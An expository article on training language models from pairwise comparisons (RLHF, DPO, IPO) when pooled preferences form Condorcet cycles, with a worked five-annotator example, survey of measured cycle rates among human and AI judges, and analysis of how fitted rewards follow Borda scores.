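# Preference-based training of AI policies when preferences are cyclic and no Condorcet winner exists

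## What is a preference cycle, and how are models trained on comparisons?

Preference-based training is the stage of development in which a language model learns from judgements about which of two responses is better. A developer collects two responses to a prompt and has a judge, usually a person or another AI model, pick one. Developers rely on comparisons because people recognise a good answer far more easily than they can write down what makes it good, as the survey *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) points out.

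In the eighteenth century, the Marquis de Condorcet showed that a majority of voters can prefer A to B, a majority B to C, and a majority C to A, even when each voter's own preferences are consistent. This is the Condorcet paradox, a result in social choice theory, the mathematical study of how groups turn individual preferences into collective decisions. The same cycle can arise when annotators compare a language model's responses and their preferences are pooled.

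For a fixed prompt, a *policy* π is the model's probability distribution over responses, which training changes. If π(A) = 0.3, the model returns A in about thirty of a hundred runs. The *preference matrix* P for that prompt contains the probability P(y ≻ y') that a randomly drawn judge prefers response y to response y'. The two entries for a pair sum to one, and a response compared with itself scores one half. The *margin matrix* M contains the differences M(y, y') = P(y ≻ y') − P(y' ≻ y). Response y *beats* y' when P(y ≻ y') is above one half or, equivalently, when M(y, y') is positive.

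A *Condorcet winner* is a response that beats every other response. A *preference cycle* is a set of responses in which each beats the next and the last beats the first. The *Smith set* is the smallest non-empty set of responses whose members all beat every response outside it. If there is a Condorcet winner, it is the only member of the Smith set.

### Five annotators

Suppose five annotators rank three responses. One ranks them A ≻ B ≻ C, two rank them B ≻ C ≻ A, and two rank them C ≻ A ≻ B. Counting the annotators' preferences for each pair gives the following table, which shows the entry of P followed by the margin in brackets.

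| Row against column | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 (0) | 0.6 (+0.2) | 0.2 (−0.6) |
| B | 0.4 (−0.2) | 0.5 (0) | 0.6 (+0.2) |
| C | 0.8 (+0.6) | 0.4 (−0.2) | 0.5 (0) |

Each of the five annotators holds a strict ranking, so anyone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. The group's majority preferences still form a cycle: A beats B by three votes to two, B beats C by three to two, and C beats A by four to one. This is possible because a different set of annotators makes up the majority in each comparison. The annotator who ranks A ≻ B ≻ C votes with the majority in the first two comparisons and against it in the third, and each of the other four also votes with the majority twice and against it once.

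There is no Condorcet winner here, and the Smith set is {A, B, C}. Adding a fourth response D that all five annotators ranked last would change neither fact.

The textbook version of the paradox splits the population into equal thirds, so every majority is two thirds. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (Liu, Long and colleagues, 2025) uses that version and also gives a general test for three responses. The group preference is cyclic exactly when the shares of judges who hold A ≻ B, B ≻ C and C ≻ A all exceed one half or all fall below it. The five annotators' shares are 0.6, 0.6 and 0.8, so their group preference is cyclic. The unequal shares are useful because in a symmetric cycle the three responses are interchangeable, and most methods would treat them alike. Here C's win over A is much larger than the other two, so methods that respond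 differently to the size of a win give different results.

A preference cycle can exist even when there is a Condorcet winner. Liu and colleagues construct a case with four responses in which the first three form a cycle, while the fourth beats them by 0.53, 0.52 and 0.51. A training method can aim for the fourth response, since a majority prefers it to each of the others. If there is no Condorcet winner and there are no exact ties, however, there must be a cycle. Every response then loses to at least one other, so a path that moves from each response to one that beats it never reaches a dead end. Because the list is finite, the path must eventually return to a response it has already visited, which completes a cycle. Liu and colleagues also prove that any cycle implies a cycle of three among the same responses. The difficult case for training is therefore a cycle at the top, with no response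 above it.

### Where cycles come from

Preference cycles can arise from disagreement between people, as with the five annotators. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2024) gives another example, in which three people each score three responses on a private numerical scale. Each person's scores are totally ordered, but the averaged preferences form a cycle in which two thirds of the people prefer each response to the next.

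Cycles can also come from pooling criteria. One judge might decide a fifth of all comparisons on accuracy, two fifths on brevity and two fifths on tone. If the ranking is A ≻ B ≻ C on accuracy, B ≻ C ≻ A on brevity and C ≻ A ≻ B on tone, the preference matrix is identical to that of the five annotators. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) applies the same idea to choices that language models make. On this account, a model draws on several coherent orderings, and a cycle appears in its repeated choices only when an analyst averages over them. Analysts usually treat such a cycle as noise around one underlying ranking.

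Finally, a judge may be inconsistent. Psychologists have argued for decades over whether individual people have cyclic preferences, as Munos and colleagues note. For AI judges the evidence is more direct. In *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025) asked two OpenAI models, GPT-4-Turbo and the weaker GPT-3.5-Turbo, to compare answers from three systems to the same instruction, and both gave cyclic verdicts on some instructions. Part of the cause was position bias, a tendency to favour a response because of where it appears in the prompt. A judge that always picks the first response will produce a cycle if it sees A before B, B before C and C before A. GPT-3.5-Turbo was the less consistent judge. Xu and colleagues suspect that it could not tell the answers apart in quality, so its biases determined its verdicts.

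What a developer should do about a cycle depends on its source. Showing each pair in both orders and averaging the verdicts cancels a simple position bias and removes any cycle due only to that bias. More careful measurement will not remove the cycle among the five annotators, because that cycle accurately reflects what they want. A training algorithm usually cannot tell these cases apart. Halpern and colleagues observe that most methods take only the pairwise probabilities as input, and several quite different situations can produce the same probabilities.

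### How developers train on comparisons

*Reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF) works in two stages. The developer first fits a *reward model*, a function r that assigns each response a single number. The usual choice is the Bradley–Terry model, which assumes that preference depends only on the difference between two rewards:

P(y ≻ y') = σ(r(y) − r(y')), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)).

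Equal rewards give a probability of 0.5, and a gap of 1 gives about 0.73. Fitting the model means choosing rewards that make the recorded choices as likely as possible. In the second stage, the language model generates new responses, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the language model's weights to make high-scoring responses more likely. *Large Language Models* (2026), an overview for engineers, describes this pipeline using proximal policy optimization (PPO) for the reinforcement learning step.

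Developers do not let the policy chase reward without limit. They start from a *reference policy*, π_ref, typically a model that has already learned from example answers through supervised fine-tuning, and they charge the new policy for moving away from it. The objective is to maximise

E[r(y)] − τ KL(π ‖ π_ref),

where the expectation is over responses y drawn from π, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the sum over responses of π(y) log(π(y)/π_ref(y)). The divergence is zero when the two policies agree. If the reference policy spreads its probability evenly over three responses and the new policy always gives one of them, the divergence is log 3, or about 1.1. If the chosen response had a reference probability of one in a thousand, it is about 6.9. The constant τ sets the price. Munos and colleagues give two reasons for paying it: the learned preferences may be more accurate for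 responses like those the reference policy produces, and a developer may want to stay close to a policy already known to be safe.

The best policy under this objective has a simple form. It multiplies each reference probability by exp(r(y)/τ) and rescales so that the total is one. A weak penalty therefore magnifies small differences. Take two responses that are equally likely under the reference policy and differ in reward by 0.1. With τ = 1 the better one becomes about 1.1 times as likely as the other; with τ = 0.01 it becomes about 22,000 times as likely. Liu and colleagues remark that τ is typically small in practice, so errors in the reward can have large effects on what the model finally produces. (Symbols vary here. Halpern and colleagues write 1/β for the strength of the penalty, whereas *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* (2026) uses β itself, so a large β means a weak penalty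 in one and a strong penalty in the other.)

*Direct preference optimization* (DPO) trains the policy without a separate reward model or a reinforcement learning loop. As *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?* (2026) explains, it uses the formula for the best policy. Solving that formula for the reward gives r(y) = τ log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) plus a constant that is the same for every response to the prompt. The constant cancels because the Bradley–Terry model uses only differences between rewards. The preference probability can then be written in terms of the policy alone, and DPO adjusts the policy to fit the recorded pairs. DPO still relies on the Bradley–Terry assumption, with the policy's log-ratio serving as the reward.

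DPO is widely used. *Jais 2* (2026), the technical report on a family of Arabic-centric models, adopts it and lists Qwen 3, Llama 4 and Phi-4 among earlier models that did so. According to *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026), the openly released OLMo 3 and Tülu 3 are trained with supervised fine-tuning, then DPO, then reinforcement learning on rewards that a program can verify. Some of the preference data in such pipelines is created without judging individual responses. For 125,000 of OLMo 3's pairs, the developers labelled a 32-billion-parameter model's response as preferred and a 0.6-billion-parameter model's response as rejected.

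*Identity preference optimization* (IPO) is partly a response to DPO's tendency to overfit its preference data, which *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026) mentions when comparing the two. If every recorded judgement favours the same response, the Bradley–Terry formula matches a probability of 1 only when the reward gap is infinite, and no finite penalty can limit an infinite gap. IPO instead uses the preference probability itself, which can never exceed 1. It maximizes the policy's probability of beating a fixed competitor, minus the KL penalty. That probability is the average entry of P when one response is drawn from each policy. For example, if the competitor gives B half the time and C half the time, a policy that always gives A wins with probability 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.4.

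The remaining family of methods keeps the whole table. A *pairwise preference model* takes a prompt and two responses together and estimates P(y ≻ y') directly. It can therefore represent a cycle, which a reward model cannot do because no scores satisfy r(A) > r(B) > r(C) > r(A). Ranking K candidates with a pairwise model takes on the order of K² evaluations. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a design that needs less computation, the General Preference Model, which maps each response to a vector and computes preferences from pairs of vectors. In its simplest form the vectors are two-dimensional, and three vectors spaced evenly around a circle reproduce rock-paper-scissors.

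In the method of Munos and colleagues, the current policy and an opponent policy then each generate a response, and the preference model's comparison of the two serves as the reward. The opponent can be the current policy itself (*self-play*) or a blend of the current policy and the reference policy. This procedure does not require the responses to have a consistent ranking.

### What should training converge to?

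A learning rule has to converge to something to yield a usable model. In the five-annotator example, each single response is a poor candidate under majority comparison alone, because a majority of annotators prefers a specific alternative. If the policy always gives A, four of the five annotators would rather have C. If it always gives C, three would rather have B, and if it always gives B, three would rather have A. One proposal is to aim for a particular random mixture of the three responses, called the maximal lottery.

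## How often do real preferences form cycles?

The maximal lottery differs from a single best response only when no response beats all the others, so its practical importance depends on how often that happens. Cycles are almost unavoidable in mathematical models of random opinion but rare in surveys of voters. Their frequency in judgements of AI output falls between the two, and many of those cycles come from too few labels or an inconsistent judge.

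### What the theorems prove

Liu and colleagues ask when a reward model can agree with every majority, meaning that r(y) > r(y') whenever P(y ≻ y') is above one half. They place no other constraint on the rewards, which need not fit the Bradley–Terry formula. They prove that, without exact ties, such a reward model exists if and only if the preferences contain no cycle. No set of rewards can match a cycle, so the new part is the proof that a reward model exists whenever there is no cycle. In that case, some response beats all the others. It gets the highest reward, the response that beats all the remaining ones gets the next highest, and so on.

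Preferences without cycles may still not fit a Bradley–Terry model exactly. If the model gives response A a 0.6 probability of beating B, and B a 0.6 probability of beating C, it must give A a probability of about 0.69 of beating C, because the odds multiply (1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25). If the true probability is 0.9, the model's rewards can still rank the three responses correctly, but they cannot match all three probabilities.

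Liu and colleagues also calculate how likely a cycle is when at least three labellers rank n responses. Each labeller's ranking is strict and drawn independently. In the simplest case, known as impartial culture, all rankings are equally likely. The probability of at least one cycle is then at least 1 − c₁e^(−c₂n), where c₁ and c₂ are positive constants, so it approaches one exponentially fast as n grows.

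Under impartial culture, where every ranking is equally likely, three labellers can rank three responses in 6 × 6 × 6 = 216 equally likely ways. Of these, 12 give a cycle, or one in eighteen. If a longer list of n responses is split into separate groups of three, the groups are independent, so the chance that none of them is cyclic is (17/18)^(n/3). That is about 15% for 99 responses and 0.3% for 300.

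The same kind of bound holds under the more flexible Luce model, in which some responses are more popular than others. Each response has a positive weight λ. A labeller ranks the responses by picking a favourite with probability proportional to its weight, then picking the next from those left in the same way, and so on. The weights must all lie between two fixed limits, and the constants in the bound depend on those limits and on the number of labellers.

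The underlying population in the Luce model has no cyclic preferences. A labeller ranks y above y' with probability λ/(λ + λ'), which is the Bradley–Terry formula with log λ as the reward. If the weights differ and the list of responses is fixed, a large enough panel will almost certainly recover a consistent ranking. Cycles arise in the theorem because the panel size stays fixed while the list grows. The theorem therefore describes the votes of a finite panel and doesn't establish whether the population behind it has cyclic preferences. A Condorcet winner can exist even when the responses ranked below it form a cycle, so Liu and colleagues bound the probability of a Condorcet winner separately. That probability also tends to zero, but much more slowly, falling roughly as 1/√n with three labellers.

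### Elections and individual choices

Both models leave out the correlation between real opinions. A voter who likes one left-wing party, for example, will probably like another. *On the prevalence of Condorcet's paradox* (Barbaro and Kurella, 2025) reports the largest test, which used surveys from 253 national elections in 59 countries. About 424,000 respondents had rated parties or candidates on an eleven-point scale, and Barbaro and Kurella turned the ratings into rankings. All 212 parliamentary elections had a Condorcet winner, as did 40 of the 41 presidential elections. The exception was Peru in 2011, which also had a Condorcet winner after they reweighted the sample to correct for under-represented voters. Of all 8,099 sets of three alternatives, including those below the winner, 5 (0.06%) formed cycles.

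Close results did not make cycles much more likely. In the sample for the 2017 Dutch election, the centre-left D66 beat the conservative VVD by 342 respondents to 327, and the VVD beat the green party GroenLinks by 376 to 368. Reversing both results would create a cycle. The margins were only 15 and 8 respondents, but the only ranking that favours both reversals is GroenLinks ≻ VVD ≻ D66, which about 5% of respondents held. Barbaro and Kurella explain the general pattern by ideology, because voters seldom rank the party in the middle last.

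Cycles are more common in smaller and less political votes. Andrew Myers, who runs an online voting service, found them in 17% of its non-political polls with at least 10 votes, 2.1% of those with at least 100 and 1.2% of those with at least 300. A prompt with a handful of annotators is more like the small polls than like a national election.

Cycles in one person's preferences have been hard to establish. In 1969 the psychologist Amos Tversky offered students a series of gambles in which each slightly larger prize came with a slightly smaller chance of winning. From eighteen students, he selected eight whose earlier choices suggested intransitivity and gave them each pair of gambles twenty times. Several chose the larger prize when the two gambles were similar and the better odds when they were further apart, which makes a cycle. Geoffrey Iverson and Jean-Claude Falmagne re-analysed the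 data in 1985 and found a statistically significant violation of transitivity in only one of the eight. In 2011 Michel Regenwetter and colleagues argued that most data of this kind fit a simpler account, in which a person's ranking is always transitive but changes from one occasion to the next.

### How few labels create a false cycle

That dispute turned on sampling noise, and the same problem affects preference data for AI models. Suppose the population prefers A to B with probability 0.6, B to C with 0.6 and A to C with 0.7. There is no cycle. A developer collects k labels for each pair, each from a different person, and records the majority. Let a, b and c be the chances that the recorded majority is right for the three pairs. A false cycle appears with probability

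ab(1 − c) + (1 − a)(1 − b)c,

because a cycle in one direction needs only the A–C result to be wrong, and a cycle in the other needs both of the others to be wrong. With one label per pair this is 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.3 + 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.22. The last column of the table repeats the calculation for a near-tie, with true probabilities of 0.52, 0.52 and 0.54.

| Labels per pair | Chance of a false cycle, clear preference | Chance of a false cycle, near-tie |
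|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22% | 25% |
| 3 | 19% | 25% |
| 5 | 16% | 25% |
| 25 | 4% | 23% |
| 101 | 0.04% | 18% |
| 1,001 | practically 0 | 1.5% |

Five labels per pair therefore do little to prevent false cycles, and for near-ties even a hundred are not enough. Having the same people judge all three pairs helps, because each person's ranking is consistent. When three responses are equally good, using different judges for each pair produces a cycle 25% of the time, while a panel whose members each rank all three produces one 5.6% of the time with three members and 8.8% with a very large number.

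*Game Arena* (2026) shows the same effect in real games between eight language models. The full record of wins and losses contains no cycle, but random samples of 1,000 games contain about two cycles each.

### Human judgements of AI output

Near-ties are common when people judge AI responses. In *Hidden Consensus* (2026), three annotators judged the responses to each of 107 prompts, and for 79.4% of the prompts at least two accepted more than one response. Individual judgements are also unstable. In PRISM, a dataset of people's ratings of AI responses, the median annotator gave scores at least 15 points apart on more than half of the pairs of similar prompts they rated (*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, 2026).

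In *TASTE* (Zhu, Hirsch and colleagues, 2026), five professional designers compared every pair of four AI-generated images for each prompt, with 80 prompts for each of nine criteria. Five people ranking at random would produce at least one majority cycle on 21.1% of prompts, and the observed rate was at or below that level on every criterion. With so few designers, these rates cannot distinguish real cycles from chance. No single designer's recorded choices form a cycle, but the designers kept choosing until their ranking had settled, which may have removed inconsistencies.

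Chatbot Arena is a website where visitors compare answers from two anonymous models. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (2026) analyses 15,001 of its votes, covering 74 pairs of models with at least 100 decisive votes per pair. The method uses log-odds, log(P/(1 − P)). If every model had a Bradley–Terry score, the log-odds around any loop would add up to zero. For the five annotators they add up to 0.41 + 0.41 + 1.39 = 2.2. The analysis splits the log-odds into a part that scores can explain and a cyclic part that they cannot, and measures each by its sum of squares. The cyclic part is 72% of the total for the five annotators and 4.2% for Chatbot Arena.

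Noise alone would produce some of that 4.2%. Votes simulated from a Bradley–Terry model, with the same number of votes per pair, gave 2.5% on average, and fewer than 1% of runs reached 4.2%. The departure from a single score is therefore probably real but small. It also need not involve a majority cycle, because log-odds can fail to add up even when every majority agrees with one ranking. Pooling votes across many prompts and visitors can itself create a cyclic part, and the votes compare whole models rather than responses to one prompt.

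### AI judges

An AI judge can compare every pair in a large set, so researchers can count its cycles directly. Xu and colleagues did this for three systems' answers to each instruction. Gupta and Kumar (2026), in *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability*, had four models compare eight summaries of each of 30 documents. Jahan, Iqbal and Ray Choudhury (2026), in *LFQA-HP-1M*, tested three models on long answers to questions. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) reports a cycle rate for a set of GPT-4o's labels. The model JEV compared 80 responses, and *JEV versus LLMs* (2026) covers all 82,160 triples among them. A judge choosing at random would make 25% of triples cyclic.

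| Study | Judge | Cyclic share |
|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | GPT-4-Turbo | 4.0–8.5% of instructions |
| Xu and colleagues | GPT-3.5-Turbo | 21–23% of instructions |
| Gupta and Kumar | Four models, judging coherence | 0.8–4.1% of triples |
| Jahan and colleagues | GPT-4o | 4.7% of testable triples |
| Jahan and colleagues | Llama-4-Scout | 12.2% of testable triples |
| Jahan and colleagues | Gemini-2.5-flash | 15.3% of testable triples |
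| *Judgment Distribution* | GPT-4o | 2.0% |
| *JEV versus LLMs* | JEV | 0.8% of triples |

The rates are not fully comparable because Jahan and colleagues leave out triples in which the first two verdicts imply nothing about the third, which raises their figures. Most of the judges are also well behind current models.

A low rate of cyclic triples can still affect many prompts. Eight summaries form 56 triples, so even though only 0.8% of Llama-3.1-70B's triples were cyclic, a third of the documents had at least one cycle. Across all four judges and four criteria, the share of documents with a cycle was as high as two thirds. The cycles were also concentrated in certain documents. On one, 30% of Mistral-Small's triples were cyclic, which is more than expected by chance.

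Much of this comes from near-ties combined with position bias. Swapping the order of the two statements changed the winner in 37% of pairs when JEV was least certain of its choice, and in none of 12,103 pairs when it was more than 95% certain. GPT-4-Turbo's highest rate in the study by Xu and colleagues, 8.5%, came from three systems of similar quality. Averaging over both orders, instead of choosing one at random, reduced its cycles by 17% to 44%. *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026) found the same problem outside the judging of responses. Llama 4's choices within one group of moral violations fitted a single ranking when the situations appeared in one order and contained a cycle when they appeared in the other.

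GPT-4-Turbo still gave some cyclic verdicts on instructions where the order of the answers never changed its choices, so position bias does not explain every cycle. Xu and colleagues suggest that the judge applies different criteria to different pairs when the answers are similar in quality. Asking for step-by-step reasoning reduced position bias but increased the number of cycles. *Judgment Distribution* also found more cycles with such reasoning, even though accuracy rose.

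*Can LLMs Rank?* (Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues, 2026) shows that if items are evenly spaced in quality and the judge makes Bradley–Terry errors, nearly all cycles occur among close neighbours, and the cyclic share of triples shrinks as the list grows. When three small models ranked people for housing support and emergency care, the share stayed constant. This is weaker evidence against simple noise as the cause than it appears, because the researchers formed the smaller sets by sampling at random from the larger ones, which leaves the expected share unchanged whatever causes the cycles.

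Removing cycles has given mixed results. *Towards Acyclic Preference Evaluation of Language Models via Multiple Evaluators* (2024) reports that it improved response selection, model ranking and instruction tuning, and concludes that most cycles were noise. Gupta and Kumar also regard cycles as noise, but found that repairing them did not consistently bring the judges' rankings closer to human ones. An improvement after removal does not prove that the cycles were noise, because a method that needs a ranking may work better on acyclic data even if the real preferences are cyclic.

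### Pooled criteria and the size of the problem

When several criteria vote on which response is better, there are few voters, and they can disagree systematically. *Beyond Arrow* (2026) treats six measures of language models, including accuracy, running time and output length, as possible voters. For each subject in MMLU, a benchmark of exam questions, it takes the measures three at a time and looks for three models whose majority comparisons form a cycle. It finds at least one cycle in 51 of the 57 subjects. But there are twenty ways to choose three measures and many ways to choose three models, so a subject can contain a cycle even if most of these choices don't produce one.

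Other collections were built to contain cycles. *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (2024) describes four sets of 216 to 363 examples from UltraFeedback, which rates responses on four criteria. The cycles come from comparing some pairs on one criterion and the rest on another. Other researchers have built 118 cyclic preference matrices from HelpSteer, a similar dataset. These collections are useful for testing algorithms, but they do not measure how often a fixed way of combining criteria produces a cycle.

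For human labels, the evidence suggests that strong majority cycles are rare in large populations and that false cycles are common in small samples. The claim about large populations is partly extrapolated from elections and from comparisons of whole models, because in none of these studies did a large panel compare three responses to the same prompt. Existing datasets may also hide disagreement. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 15,000 people in five countries and found that their preferences varied much more than the responses of 21 language models. If the candidate responses are nearly alike, annotators have little chance to express the differences that could form a cycle.

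AI judges produce cycles often enough to matter whenever training compares many responses to a prompt. Most of these cycles seem to involve responses of similar quality, so choosing the wrong one makes little difference. Pooling different criteria is the most likely source of strong, lasting cycles, because more labels cannot resolve conflicts between the criteria.

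## What do reward models and offline methods learn from a cycle?

A reward model cannot represent a cycle, but it still produces a ranking when preferences are cyclic. The fitted rewards order the responses by *Borda score*, a response's average probability of winning against the other candidates. DPO gives the same ranking, as does IPO, which uses a different formula. Both are *offline* methods, which learn from a fixed set of comparisons instead of generating new responses during training. Given the five annotators' preferences, with every pair compared equally often, all three methods favour C, even though 60% of the annotators prefer B to C.

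### Why the rewards follow the Borda score

Jean-Charles de Borda proposed a voting rule in which each voter gives a candidate one point for every rival ranked below it. Dividing a candidate's points by the number of voters times the number of rivals gives its Borda score, which is its average probability of beating a rival. In the five-annotator example, A beats B with probability 0.6 and C with probability 0.2, so its Borda score is 0.4. B scores 0.5 and C scores 0.6.

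Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved that a Bradley–Terry reward model ranks responses in exactly this order under three conditions: the data cover all pairs equally often, there is an unlimited amount of data, and the model can assign any reward to any response. The reason lies in how the fit balances its errors. Raising the reward of response y slightly changes the training loss at a rate proportional to

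Σ_z [σ(r(y) − r(z)) − P(y ≻ z)],

where z runs over the other responses. At the best fit this sum is zero for every y, so the wins that the model predicts for a response add up to the wins it actually has. A higher reward also means a higher predicted chance against any given opponent. The response with the higher reward therefore has more predicted wins, and because predicted and actual totals match, it has more actual wins too.

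Ernst Zermelo found this matching condition in 1929, and others rediscovered it several times. As Halpern and colleagues recount, the early versions assumed that preferences follow the Bradley–Terry formula. The result holds without that assumption, so it also applies to cyclic preferences.

For the five annotators, the matching condition gives rewards of about −0.27 for A, 0 for B and 0.27 for C. With these rewards, A's predicted chance of winning is 0.43 against B and 0.37 against C. These add up to 0.8, as do its actual win rates of 0.6 and 0.2, but the individual comparisons fit much less well.

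| Comparison | Share of annotators | Fitted probability |
|---|---|---|
| A over B | 0.60 | 0.43 |
| B over C | 0.60 | 0.43 |
| C over A | 0.80 | 0.63 |

The model reverses two of the three majorities. Every fitted probability is too low by the same amount, about 0.17, because with three responses, only an error of equal size around the whole loop leaves all the totals unchanged.

Because only the totals matter, very different populations can produce the same rewards. If 57% of judges preferred B to A, 57% preferred C to B and 63% preferred C to A, there would be no cycle and C would be the Condorcet winner. The fitted rewards would still be −0.27, 0 and 0.27, so nobody could tell from them alone which population had supplied the labels.

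The cycle raises the lowest training loss a reward model can reach. Guessing 50% for every pair gives an average loss of 0.693, and knowing the five annotators' true probabilities would give 0.615. The best reward model reaches 0.675, achieving less than a quarter of the possible improvement. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026) proves that cycles always raise the minimum loss in this way, because their log-odds do not add up to zero around the loop.

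A larger or better-informed reward model does not remove the floor. A model that cannot distinguish two responses must give them equal rewards, which loses information but can also hide a cycle that runs through them. A model with a richer representation of the text distinguishes more responses, so it hides fewer cycles. Dong and colleagues tested this on ratings of jokes, rankings of sushi and comparisons of chatbot answers, and found that the excess loss was often lowest for a representation of intermediate size.

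### How close real reward models come

Siththaranjan and colleagues checked the theorem in a small artificial setting where they knew the true preferences, and the learned rewards closely matched the Borda scores. They also trained language-model reward models on a public dataset in which annotators judged half of the comparisons for helpfulness and the other half for harmlessness. They tested these models on prompts designed to trick a model into giving a harmful answer, each with one safe response and one harmful one. The reward model trained only on helpfulness judgements preferred the harmful response 52% of the time, compared with 4% for the model trained only on harmlessness and 25% for the model trained on both. The combined model behaves like a compromise between the two criteria, which is consistent with Borda averaging, but they did not measure Borda scores directly in this experiment.

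Restricting the reward function can produce rankings that are worse than Borda's. *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (Hollender and Kraiczy, 2026) studies cases in which every judge prefers one response to another but the fitted reward ranks them the other way. This cannot happen with Borda scores when each judge has a consistent ranking. Earlier work had shown the failure for linear rewards, and the paper extends it to polynomials of any fixed degree and to small neural networks with bounded weights. A reward function with limited flexibility gives most weight to the comparisons that affect the loss most, and fitting them can mean misranking a pair on which all judges agree. For linear rewards, the paper shows that suitably uniform comparison data restore agreement with unanimous preferences. Even then, the rewards can contradict majority preferences that form a consistent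 ranking.

### From rewards to a policy

With a uniform reference policy and τ = 0.1, the best policy chooses C about 93% of the time, B about 6% and A about 0.4%. The reward gap of 0.27 between C and B makes C about fifteen times as likely as B. With τ = 1, the policy is much more even, at 43% for C, 33% for B and 25% for A. Both policies choose C more often than B, even though three of the five annotators prefer B to C.

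The choice of C can be defended because C loses to B by one vote and beats A by three, so it has the broadest support overall. Halpern and colleagues describe the Borda rule as favouring responses that are acceptable against many alternatives over those with a narrow majority behind them. The usual criticism is that this rewards bland answers. In a cycle, another problem is that the policy concentrates on one response and gives almost no weight to the majority that prefers another.

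Developers can also lose the information that separates the three responses by recording only the majority's choice for each pair, without the size of the majority. Many prominent systems do this, according to Halpern and colleagues. Fitting rewards to such labels ranks responses by how many pairwise contests they win (the Copeland rule). A, B and C each win one contest and lose one, so their rewards are equal and the policy stays at the reference policy. The same five people's votes therefore produce 93% C if the developer keeps the majority sizes, and an even three-way split if the developer discards them.

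In a perfectly symmetric cycle, such as the one with three two-thirds majorities, the Borda scores are equal even with full information. Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues (2025) point out in *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* that randomness in training will then give one response a slightly higher reward and tilt the model towards it for no good reason. The tilt can be large. With 100 labels for each pair, sampling noise alone gives the gap between two fitted rewards a standard deviation of about 0.15. A gap of that size makes one response nearly five times as likely as the other when τ = 0.1, and millions of times as likely when τ = 0.01.

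Borda scoring also gives annotators a reason to misreport their preferences, as Siththaranjan and colleagues note. The annotator who ranks A ≻ B ≻ C gets C, their least favourite response, 93% of the time. If they claim to prefer B to A, the average chances of winning become 0.3 for A, 0.6 for B and 0.6 for C. The policy then gives B and C about half the time each, which is much better for this annotator. The false report also makes B a Condorcet winner, with 60% support against both A and C, but the reward model still scores it the same as C.

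### What IPO and DPO do with the same comparisons

IPO's fixed competitor is the distribution μ from which the developer draws responses for comparison. Write (Pμ)(y) for the sum over y' of P(y ≻ y')μ(y'), which is the probability that y beats a response drawn from μ. This is y's Borda score against μ. The objective is then to maximise

Σ_y π(y)(Pμ)(y) − τ KL(π ‖ π_ref).

At the maximum, shifting a little probability from one response to another cannot help. This requires (Pμ)(y) − τ log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) to have the same value for every response. Rearranging gives the closed form

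π(y) ∝ π_ref(y) exp((Pμ)(y)/τ).

It is the formula for the best policy in RLHF, with the Borda score in place of the reward. If μ is uniform over A, B and C, a response is sometimes compared with itself, which counts as half a win, so the Borda scores of A, B and C are 0.433, 0.5 and 0.567. With a uniform reference policy and τ = 0.1, the policy gives A with probability 0.15, B with 0.29 and C with 0.56.

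IPO's policy is more even than RLHF's, which puts 93% on C, mainly because RLHF uses Bradley–Terry rewards and IPO uses Borda scores, which are on a different scale. Near zero, a reward difference of 0.1 changes the Bradley–Terry probability by only about 0.025, so the rewards are about four times as far apart as the Borda scores. IPO with τ = 0.025 would also put about 93% on C.

In practice, a developer has labelled pairs and does not know P. *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks*, a 2024 survey, gives the loss that IPO uses in this case. For each labelled pair, the gap is the winner's log-ratio log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) minus the loser's, and the loss penalises its squared distance from 1/(2τ). If 60% of annotators prefer A to B, the target for A's log-ratio minus B's is 1/(2τ) for most labels and −1/(2τ) for the rest. The average target is M(A, B)/(2τ),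 which is 1 when τ = 0.1. It is also 1 for B over C, and 3 for C over A. These average targets add up to 5 around the loop, but the policy's actual gaps must add up to zero. Under uniform sampling, the least-squares fit falls short of each target by 5/3, which gives the policy above.

DPO has no such closed form, but its loss is the usual one for reward models, as *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) explains. If the policy can take any form, minimizing that loss gives the same policy as fitting Bradley–Terry rewards and then finding the best policy for them. With the same data and the same τ, DPO therefore puts 93% on C too.

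The methods differ more when labels are scarce. With one label per pair and no cycle, DPO has no finite optimum, just as when every judgement favours the same response. If the three labels form a cycle, the best rewards are all equal, and DPO stays at the reference policy. More generally, Hollender and Kraiczy observe that disagreement in the data acts like a limit on the size of the rewards. IPO's targets are finite with or without a cycle. In a synthetic experiment described in the 2024 survey, DPO was prone to overfitting and IPO could avoid it.

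### How the choice of comparisons changes the favourite

So far every response has appeared equally often, but a developer who draws responses from an existing model will see some far more often than others. The table shows the policies learned when one response makes up 80% of the draws and each of the others 10%, with a uniform reference policy and τ = 0.1. Percentages are for A, B and C, in that order.

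| Most common response in the data | IPO policy | DPO policy |
|---|---|---|
| None (equal shares) | 15, 29, 56 | 0.4, 6, 93 |
| A | 7, 4, 88 | 0, 0, 100 |
| B | 51, 31, 19 | 87, 12, 2 |
| C | 3, 60, 37 | 0, 89, 11 |

Any of the three responses can be the favourite, although the annotators' preferences are the same in every row. The favourite is the response that beats the most common one. It can therefore keep changing if the developer draws new comparisons from the trained model and repeats the process.

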